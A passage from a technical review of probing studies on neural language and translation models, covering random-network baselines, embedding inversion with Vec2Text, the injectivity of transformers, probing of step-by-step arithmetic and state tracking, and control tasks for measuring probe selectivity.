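| Top-level constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
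| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 89.5 |
| Whether a noun or verb is replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

The translation encoder beats its untrained counterpart on every row, but not always by much. On tense it gains 3 points and still falls short of the plain average, because in 95 per cent of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. The object's grammatical number matches the most common number in the sentence less often (79 per cent), and on that task the translation encoder leads the average by nearly 10 points.

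In the word content task, each sentence contained exactly one of 1,000 mid-frequency words, and the probe had to identify it. The German and Finnish systems scored 53 per cent, close to the French one. The autoencoder scored only 23 per cent, which is puzzling, as its result on grammatical voice was, because a network that copies a sentence has to keep its words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores them in a complex form that their probe cannot easily read. The encoder trained to write parse trees scored even lower, at 14 per cent, but unlike the autoencoder it does not need to keep the words, because its output contains only grammatical labels.

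The average does so well on this task because random vectors in many dimensions hardly interfere with one another. A linear probe can test for a word by taking the dot product of the average and that word's vector. If the vectors were random and of equal norm, the word's own contribution would exceed the typical interference from the others by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of words in the sentence. With 300 dimensions and 15 words, the factor is about 4.5, which is usually enough to pick one word out of 1,000. Real word vectors can interfere more, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors.

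With max pooling, a probe recovered the word from the untrained encoder's vector in 89 per cent of sentences, but in only 56 to 58 per cent when the same design had been trained to translate. On the final states, training instead raised the score by about 10 points. A likely reason is that pooling includes the state just after each word, before information about that word has faded, whereas an untrained network's final state has lost most of what came early in the sentence.

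Conneau and colleagues also probed the max-pooled translation encoders after each pass through the training data. Accuracy on word content improved from one pass to the next, so the drop from 89 per cent must have happened within the first pass. Accuracy on length fell as translation improved. They interpret this as the encoder losing a superficial feature as it captures deeper ones, though the grammatical scores levelled off early while BLEU kept rising.

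Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 sets of sentence vectors and found that those with higher word-content scores tended to do better on every applied task they tried, such as judging sentiment or similarity. They conclude that such tasks may not require especially abstract knowledge of the sentence.

### How a random network can score well

An untrained network still computes its states from the input words, so different inputs generally produce different states, and the probe can learn what the differences mean. Reservoir computing, an older technique, likewise trains a classifier on top of a fixed random network. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, the word vectors fed into the random network were already trained, which gave the probe a further advantage.

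Zhang and Bowman removed that advantage by making the word vectors random too. In their comparison of training tasks, they also varied how much annotated text the probe was trained on. The table gives first-layer accuracy in per cent for networks trained on 5 million sentences. The translation system, unlike the autoencoder, used attention.

| Encoder | Part of speech: all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags: all data | 10% | 1% |
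|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Translation | 95.9 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 82.4 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network scores only 2 points below the translation encoder on parts of speech. With 1 per cent of the data, fewer than 500 sentences, the gap is 18 points, and the untrained network does worse than looking up each word's most frequent tag. How much training the network seems to help therefore depends on how many examples the probe has seen, so we can't measure the effect simply by subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's.

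Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe memorises. Given enough examples, it can learn to recognise a word and its neighbours from a random state and recall the tag that went with them. A probe on the random word vectors alone scored 90.2 per cent on parts of speech, almost exactly the lookup table's score. The next layer adds information about the neighbours, so a probe that has often seen "the firms were" in training can tag "firms" correctly even if the encoder has learned no grammar.

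Zhang and Bowman's initialisation favours this strategy. They used random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, which keep an LSTM's gates close to 0.5, so the forget gate passes on about half of the old cell state at each step. Some of the rest returns through the previous hidden state, but the trace of a word still fades with distance. The nearest words are therefore the easiest to identify.

To test the explanation, they trained probes to name the word a fixed number of steps away from a given state, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes on every trained network did worse than probes on the untrained ones. The translation encoders and language models must therefore have scored better at tagging because their states were arranged in a way that suits the tags, not because neighbouring words were easier to identify. That arrangement would also explain why a few hundred sentences were enough to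 train the tagging probe. Later researchers built control tasks with random labels to measure directly how much a probe can memorise.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that the language model's small lead over translation may arise because language modelling, like tagging, works word by word. A language model is corrected at every word it reads, and tagging requires one answer per word, whereas a translation encoder is corrected only through the decoder. Reading in both directions made a much larger difference. A forward-only language model scored 83.5 per cent on supertags, 9 points below the bidirectional one.

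### Comparing states without a probe

Comparing which states lie close together avoids the problem of a probe that memorises. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, ran 100,000 sentences through LSTM and transformer translation encoders. For each occurrence of a word, they found the ten other states most similar to its own, measured by the angle between the vectors. They compared states of single words rather than sentence vectors, so the study concerns what a word's state contains besides the word itself.

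They checked each list of neighbours against two others. The first was the word's nearest neighbours among the input word vectors. The second was the word's synonyms, antonyms and more general or more specific terms in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, or GermaNet, its German counterpart. They also compared the phrase structure around each word with that around its neighbours, scoring the match from 0 to 1.

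| Measure | LSTM, English–German | Transformer, English–German | LSTM, German–English | Transformer, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours shared with the word vectors | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Neighbours related in the dictionary | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Similarity of phrase structure | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The transformer's states group words by meaning more than the LSTM's do. The LSTM's states group words slightly more by the structure around them, although the difference is negligible for German. Within the LSTM, the backward-reading part stays closer to the meaning of the individual word, while the forward-reading part moves further from it as the sentence goes on.

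Ghader and Monz attribute the contrast to recurrence, but their two systems also differed in other ways. A transformer normally adds each layer's input to its output, which carries the word vector upwards almost unchanged, and they left such connections out of their LSTM. They also overstate their result when they write that word vectors capture only 18 per cent of the information in the English LSTM states, because the figure is a proportion of shared neighbours. Comparing neighbours mainly shows what dominates a state, since similarity between vectors depends mostly on the directions in which they vary most. A probe could still read the word's identity from a direction too weak to affect which states are neighbours.

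### Rebuilding the text

Later researchers tried to recover the whole text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, worked on the vectors that search systems store in place of documents. An encoder $\phi$ turns a text $x$ into a single vector $e = \phi(x)$, and the aim is to find the text whose vector points most nearly in the same direction:

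$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

There are far too many texts to try them all, so their method, Vec2Text, guesses a text and repeatedly corrects it. A language model makes the first guess from the target vector $e$ alone, and the encoder turns that guess into a vector. A second model then takes the guess, its vector, $e$ and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. In one example, a text about a German artist, the first guess had the wrong birth date and birthplace, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

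The table shows the percentage of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and "with search" means the method pursued several candidate texts at once.

| Encoder | Length in tokens | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
| OpenAI's text-embeddings-ada-002 | 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
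| OpenAI's text-embeddings-ada-002 | 81 on average | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The vector is the same in every column, so the zeros in the first column reflect the limits of a single-pass decoder. Most of the improvement comes from encoding each new guess and giving its vector to the corrector. Without the search, a corrector given these vectors recovered 52 per cent of texts after 50 rounds, compared with 4 per cent for a corrector that was not given them.

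Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the first experiment with the released models and got 94 per cent. They also found that the method depends heavily on text length. A model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5 per cent of 32-token texts, while Morris and colleagues had reported 61 per cent for a model trained on 32-token texts.

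A language model can fill gaps from its knowledge of ordinary text, so some of a reconstruction may not come from the vector. Names and passwords are a stricter test because they are hard to guess. Morris and colleagues recovered 89 per cent of the full names in a set of clinical notes. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords but only 4 per cent of hard ones, and a second model recovered none.

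Reconstruction relies on details that are easily disrupted. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the vectors, the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13 per cent of its former value, while search quality fell by about 2 per cent. Seputis and colleagues found a similar effect when they rounded the vectors to 8 bits. On one dataset, BLEU dropped from 59 to 19 while search results did not change. Morris and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy vectors might recover more, but search evidently does not need the exact wording even when the vector contains it.

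Longer inputs to ordinary language models are much harder to recover. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several models and trained a decoder to recover 512 tokens from the last token's final state. It recovered about 5 per cent of tokens, barely more than the 4.7 per cent recovered from an untrained network. A decoder recovered 35 per cent of tokens from Llama 3.1 1b when the input was 16 tokens long and 5 per cent when it was 512. A newly trained decoder recovered 77 per cent of tokens from 512-token inputs to an autoencoder that Badger designed.

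Badger concludes that language models' vectors contain relatively little information about the input. Its experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a single-pass decoder with a limited training budget could recover little from them. Vec2Text's first guesses were never exactly right either, but it later rebuilt nearly every text from the same vectors.

### Why almost everything is present

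A mathematical result suggests that the information is hardly ever missing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer language model almost surely gives different inputs different states. Let $\mathbf{r}(s; \theta)$ be the final state at the last token of input $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one over the random initial weights,

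$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s; \theta) \neq \mathbf{r}(s'; \theta)$$

A function with this property is injective. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. The exponential and tanh qualify, but ReLU, with its sharp corner at zero, does not.
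- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different inputs and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights. Because that function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It cannot be zero for all weights, since one can choose weights that make the last position attend to the first token where the inputs differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two inputs the same state. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero. Training preserves this property because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has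 none.

Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of inputs to trained models and found no accidental collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered inputs exactly, though from the states at every position rather than from one vector. Since each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, their algorithm can find the first token by trying candidates until the computed state matches, then do the same for each later token. For GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test inputs of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) applies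 a different search method to GPT-2's last-layer states. It recovers content words almost perfectly and fails mostly on common function words.

For probing, the consequence is that presence stops being informative. If every sentence has its own state, the state determines the sentence, and with it every label $Z$ that depends only on the sentence. In the terms used earlier,

$$H(Z \mid \mathbf{h}) = 0 \quad \text{and therefore} \quad I(Z; \mathbf{h}) = H(Z)$$

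The same equations hold for tense, for the depth of the parse tree and for whether the number of letters is even. They also hold for an untrained network, because the theorem applies before training. Finding that information is present therefore cannot show what a network has learned. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, since a failed probe cannot mean that the information is missing. But a successful probe adds no evidence that the information is present, because the theorem already guarantees that it is.

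The theorem does not cover the LSTM encoders of 2016 to 2018. A similar argument may well apply, since their tanh and sigmoid functions are also real-analytic, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not give one. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. A vector of 1,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{16{,}000}$ values. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the possible sequences outnumber these values once sequences exceed about 1,025 tokens, so some sequences must share a vector. Ordinary sentences are far shorter, but even distinct vectors can differ by too little for a probe or the network's own decoder to use.

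The claim that a translation encoder's vector "retains much of the source sentence" is therefore nearly trivial if it means that the information is present. If it means that the information can be read out, the probing results support it, but only for particular properties and particular probes. From the final states of Conneau and colleagues' English–French encoder, a small probe can place a sentence's length in the right one of six ranges 84 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of the time a linear probe can identify which word from a fixed list appears in the sentence. The linear probe looked for only one word of middling frequency in each sentence, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of the sentence's words that the vector preserves. Vec2Text supports the stronger claim that nearly all the wording can be rebuilt, but for short passages and the encoders of search systems.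 Neither Morris and colleagues nor the later researchers described here tried to rebuild sentences from a translation encoder.

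## Can probes show how a network processes a sequence step by step?

A probe on a single state can show that a property such as tense is readable at that point. Probes on every state can help with the harder question of what procedure the network follows as it reads. The researcher writes down several procedures that would give the right final answer, works out the intermediate values each would hold after every symbol, and trains probes to predict those values from the states. If the states carry the values of one procedure but not those of the others, that is evidence that the network follows that procedure.

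### Two ways to work out a sum

Hupkes and colleagues tried this on arithmetic, where the intermediate values are known exactly. Their network read expressions one symbol at a time. The expressions combined whole numbers from −10 to 10 with plus, minus and brackets, as in "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", whose value is 2.

The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket it stores the result so far and the pending operator, starts again from zero, and combines the two results when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy adds each number to a running total or subtracts it as soon as the number appears. It needs no stored results, but it must keep track of whether it is adding or subtracting (the mode), because a minus before a bracket reverses the signs inside. It stores the mode at each opening bracket and restores it when that bracket closes.

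| Symbol | Cumulative total | Mode | Recursive result | Results stored by the recursive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| ten | 10 | + | 10 | 0 |
| minus | 10 | − | 10 | 0 |
| ( | 10 | − | 0 | 0, 10 |
| five | 5 | − | 5 | 0, 10 |
| plus | 5 | − | 5 | 0, 10 |
| three | 2 | − | 8 | 0, 10 |
| ) | 2 | − | 2 | 0 |
| ) | 2 | + | 2 | none |

At "three", the cumulative strategy holds 2 and the recursive strategy holds 8. They differ at only one other symbol, the second opening bracket. They agree at "five" only because 10 − 5 happens to equal 5. In a left-branching expression such as "( ( ( 8 − 5 ) + 2 ) − 1 )", all the opening brackets come first and the two strategies give the same result at every symbol, so these expressions can't be used to distinguish them.

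The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. A GRU computes

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where the gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old hidden state stays and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the new content. Each state had only 15 entries. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 such networks, each on 15,000 expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the only feedback was the correct final value. Most of them also coped with lengths they had not met in training, though their errors grew slowly with length.

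### Why the cumulative strategy fitted better

Linear probes on the best GRU predicted the cumulative totals much more accurately than the recursive results. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive results, which correspond to about 90 and 27 per cent of the variance. The two sets of values overlap, so a running total alone would predict some of the recursive results, and the 0.52 doesn't mean that the network was partly recursive.

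A probe for the mode was 98 to 100 per cent accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93 per cent accurate on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy and probably did not keep a stack of intermediate results.

However, the probes for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones, such as "( 3 + ( 1 + ( 4 − 2 ) ) )". The totals in left-branching expressions are the same under both strategies, so success on them does not favour either strategy. Under the cumulative strategy as written, left-branching expressions should also be the harder ones, because the network must restore a stored mode in the middle of the calculation. In a right-branching expression, all the closing brackets come after the last number, when the stored modes no longer matter.

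In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, the workshop version of the study, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) had interpreted the same weakness as consistent with the strategy, because left-branching expressions allow strictly local processing. In the journal version, they called it inconsistent with the strategy.

The probe's predictions also changed a little at every symbol, whereas the true cumulative total changes only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the network integrates information more gradually than their strategy does. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes something similar across the layers of GPT-2 small, a transformer language model, when it adds three numbers. In the later layers, hypotheses about each of the three possible partial sums fitted to some extent, and the fit changed gradually.

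In the dissertation *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) later proposed a refinement that would explain the flaw. Outside any bracket that follows a minus, every sign can be taken at face value, so a network needs to store the mode only when a minus precedes a bracket. The left-branching example above never requires this. If a network follows the refined strategy, its states should also encode whether the current symbol falls within the scope of a minus and how many brackets must close before that scope ends. Linear probes recovered both values with high accuracy from GRUs and LSTMs. In the best network of each type, one of the 15 units was almost enough to predict the first value. Hupkes devised the refinement after seeing where the original strategy failed, but the probes could have contradicted its new predictions.

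The method also applies to language when the sentence determines the value to be tracked. For example, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) tracked a subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) through a language model's states up to the verb.

### Counting words in a translation system

Sentence length also has a known value at every step. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) asked why neural systems stop at about the right point without an explicit rule for length. They began with a four-unit LSTM that learned to copy strings of the letters a and b. The cell state of one unit fell as the encoder read the string and rose as the decoder wrote it. When the cell state was back near its starting value, the probability of the end-of-output marker rose sharply.

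Shi, Knight and Yuret then studied a full English–French system with two layers of 1,000 units, using linear regression on the encoder's cell states to predict how many words it had read. The lower layer explained about 99 per cent of the variance in length and the upper layer about 98 per cent. No single unit fully accounted for length, but two in the upper layer, units 109 and 334, together tracked it closely. In a sample translation, these two units also reversed direction during decoding. They concluded that a collection of units controls length.

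Recurrent networks do not automatically learn to count. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, length was much harder to read from an untrained encoder than from one trained to translate. The reversal during decoding is also a more specific finding than a correlation in the encoder alone. Yet the value of a unit that tracked how much of the source sentence remained to be translated would fall and rise in much the same way as a word counter. Distinguishing the two explanations would require intervening on the units or testing sentences for which the explanations predict different values, such as short sentences with unusually long translations.

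Later work also complicated the claim about the right length. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) identified two reasons why translation systems assign high probability to an empty translation. One is label smoothing, a training method that deliberately makes a model less confident in the correct word. The other is that translations of every length end with the same very frequent marker, which raises the relative probability of stopping immediately.

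This does not contradict the counting result, because the probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If a system gives each of 20 correct words a probability of 0.7, the product is about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable. A decoder that picks the most probable word at each step would still write all 20 words.

### Could a third strategy produce the same values?

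A good fit to the cumulative strategy rules out a rival strategy only if the probe could distinguish the two. Suppose a network kept two totals, one of the numbers to add and one of the numbers to subtract. After "three" in the example, it would hold 10 and 8. It would never compute the running total of 2, but a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 would recover that total perfectly at every step by doing the subtraction itself. The network's own linear output layer could do the same at the end.

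Researchers could detect this third strategy only if they thought of it and probed for the two totals separately. A probe could not recover both totals from a state that held only their difference. Smaller departures from the cumulative strategy are even harder to rule out, because a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with any procedure whose values are closely related to the cumulative ones.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, show how easily researchers could misread probe results if they overlook a possible procedure. They trained transformers to work out the order of several objects after up to 100 reshufflings. A transformer processes all positions at once, so each candidate procedure should make the answers emerge differently across layers. If the model composed the reshufflings one at a time, a probe on layer $l$ should recover the order after about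 the first $l$ reshufflings. If it combined neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the probe should recover the order after about the first $2^l$. At layer six, the first procedure would cover about 6 reshufflings and the second about 64. A third procedure would compute the answer at every position within a fixed number of layers.

Probe accuracy grew roughly exponentially with depth, which supports pairwise combination. In some models, however, a separate probe could detect much earlier whether the reshuffling so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps. These models apparently determined whether the number was odd or even first, then worked out the rest by combining groups. Li and colleagues had not found this procedure in any earlier proposal. A probe for the order alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of model. Although Li and colleagues checked their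 conclusions with interventions, they still describe a matching pattern as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given procedure.

Probing can leave doubt about which method a network uses, even when the candidate methods compute clearly different intermediate values. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to compute the remainder of $a^2 - b^2$ after division by 113. The network could subtract the two squares or multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. Probes recovered $a^2$ and $-b^2$ almost perfectly and failed on $a+b$ and $a-b$. But $a^2$ depends on $a$ alone, so a probe might compute it from a state that only identifies $a$. The interventions and a transfer experiment, which also favoured the squares, are therefore important evidence that the network used them.

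In Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, probes and interventions disagree. Darade and Thorat trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ (counting from zero on the right) is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

To find the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ in base $B$, one can compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 1 is 15. Linear probes on the states at the symbol for $D$ explained essentially all the variance in $B^D$ and 96 per cent of the variance in $N/B^D$, which looks like strong evidence that the network follows this procedure.

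Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions receive from the symbol for $D$ with the corresponding vectors from another prompt. If those vectors passed on $N/B^D$, taking them from a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer, but it never did. When the other prompt differed only in $D$, the model switched to that prompt's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. The output positions therefore used the requested position, not the quotient that the probe had found. The model may still perform a similar calculation at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not fully analyse. Probes could also read several of the intermediate values fairly well before training.

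### Probing reasoning that is not written out

The same questions arise for models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of words. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied one such method, CODI, in which a small transformer computes six "latent" steps between the question and the answer. Their task starts with the first number in a list. Each update multiplies the current value by the next number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. For the list 6, 9, 4, the first update gives 5 (the remainder of 55) and the second gives 21.

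With two updates, a linear probe could read the intermediate value (5 in this case) at all six latent steps. Interventions confirmed that the model used this value, but not at every step where the probe could read it. Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one latent step at a time. Access to any one of the first four steps restored most of the accuracy, but access to the fifth or sixth did not. So although a probe could correctly find 5 at the sixth step, it would be misleading to conclude that the answer came from there.

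With three updates, both intermediate values were readable. From four updates onwards, and even with 31, only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan's explanation is that the task often discards its own history. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns the 50 possible remainders into only five, so the new value says little about the old one. A multiplier drawn at random from 1 to 49 preserves all the information with probability $u = 20/49$, and in a long list the expected number of updates since the last loss is

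$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{20}{29} \approx 0.7$$

A model can therefore often do well with little more than a summary of the earlier steps and the last few numbers. When the divisor is a prime such as 41, no multiplier from 1 to 40 loses information, so the whole list still matters. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value could no longer be read from the latent steps.

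Training also shaped these intermediate states. CODI learns partly from examples in which the same model writes out every intermediate value. When Liang and Pan removed both that training and the objective that ties the hidden states to it, the late values were no longer readable. Hupkes and colleagues trained their networks only on final answers, so those networks cannot have learned their running totals by imitating written steps.

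## Does a high score reflect the model or the probe?

A probe learns from labelled examples, and with enough of them it can learn the task it is meant to test the model for. Zhang and Bowman suspected this when probes on an untrained network tagged words almost as well as probes on a translation encoder. If a probe correctly labels "firms" as a plural noun, the hidden state may resemble those of other plural nouns, or it may only identify the word, whose tag the probe has memorized.

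### Labels that a probe has to memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one tag, which the word keeps in every context. To give an invented example, "run" would have the same control tag whether it was used as a noun or a verb.

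| Word | Sentence | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the firms run well | determiner | adverb |
| firms | the firms run well | plural noun | past-tense verb |
| run | the firms run well | verb | adjective |
| run | the run was long | singular noun | adjective |

Words with the same control tag have nothing else in common, so the probe must identify each word from its state and recall the tag that goes with it. The highest possible score is the proportion of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

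$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a two-layer LSTM language model from 2018 that reads in both directions, and trained their probes on 39,832 newspaper sentences. In a second task, the probe had to link each word to the word it depends on. The control version assigns each vocabulary word one of three rules at random: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for links is bilinear: it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of the entries of their vectors. The table shows percentages for ELMo's first layer.

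| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Links | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random tags, so the layer mostly helps the probe memorise and barely helps it read parts of speech. On syntactic links the hidden layer gains 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang think that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntactic trees. Even the linear probe gets 71 per cent of the random tags right, so it too can memorise.

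Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual precaution against over-powerful probes, but in most cases it did little for selectivity. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. It raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary, a criticism that applies to Belinkov and colleagues' 2017 study of translation encoders.

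The more flexible probe also often mistakenly labelled the singular name "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined separate cues for names and for the ending "-s" into a category that the states themselves did not mark. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

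### When selectivity reverses a ranking

Several studies had found that parts of speech were easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but the second layer had higher selectivity.

| States | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
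| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

They suggest that probes on layer 1 do better partly because the word is easier to identify there. Something similar could explain some of the small advantage that lower layers of translation encoders have on word forms.

Selectivity rises from layer 1 to layer 2 only because the linear probe's accuracy on the random tags falls by 6 points, from 71.2 to 65.2. Its accuracy on the real tags also falls, by 0.6 points. The reversal therefore does not show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, since a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify.

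Control tasks are still common. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tags. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's accuracy and says that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. But the untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6, which must come from the word vectors beneath it, so high selectivity is no evidence that the layers above have learned anything.

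Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. A probe can learn a random label for "firms" in training and use it in the test because the word recurs. Sentences rarely do, so if each one had its own random label, every probe would perform at chance on the test. The control has to attach its labels to something else that recurs.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will correct the model's answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the chain do this more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The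 study measures AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task. A probe receives only the hidden states $\mathbf{h}$, so it can predict a label $Z$ well only if they contain information about it. Restricting the probe therefore doesn't help to bound that information as tightly as possible. If every sentence has its own hidden states, those states also contain all the information in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this condition in 2020, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved it five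 years later for decoder-only transformers.

The argument undermines more than control tasks, because if the states contain whatever information the sentence contains, the result of a perfect probe would describe the language instead of the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make grammar easier to extract, and urge researchers to study that. They do not define ease of extraction, but warn that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it.

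They also object to how control tasks work. Real words are often ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task removes all ambiguity, so a lookup table can solve it perfectly for every word seen in training. Rewarding selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising a great many words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model itself. This method scored 74.5 per cent on a control task with random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared. Other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The selectivity measure is probably flawed because it assumes that success on a control task is due entirely to the probe. The states identify the word, so they already contain most of what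 the control task requires.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues propose changing the states and leaving the labels alone. A control function $c$ replaces a state with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The gain is the information that this step loses:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Z; \mathbf{h}) - I(Z; c(\mathbf{h})) = H(Z \mid c(\mathbf{h})) - H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$$

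They tested multilingual BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, on eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest loss on development data. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's states left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, left 0.39. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, about 4 per cent of the entropy. For the grammatical relation between two linked words, English had the largest gain, at 12 per cent.

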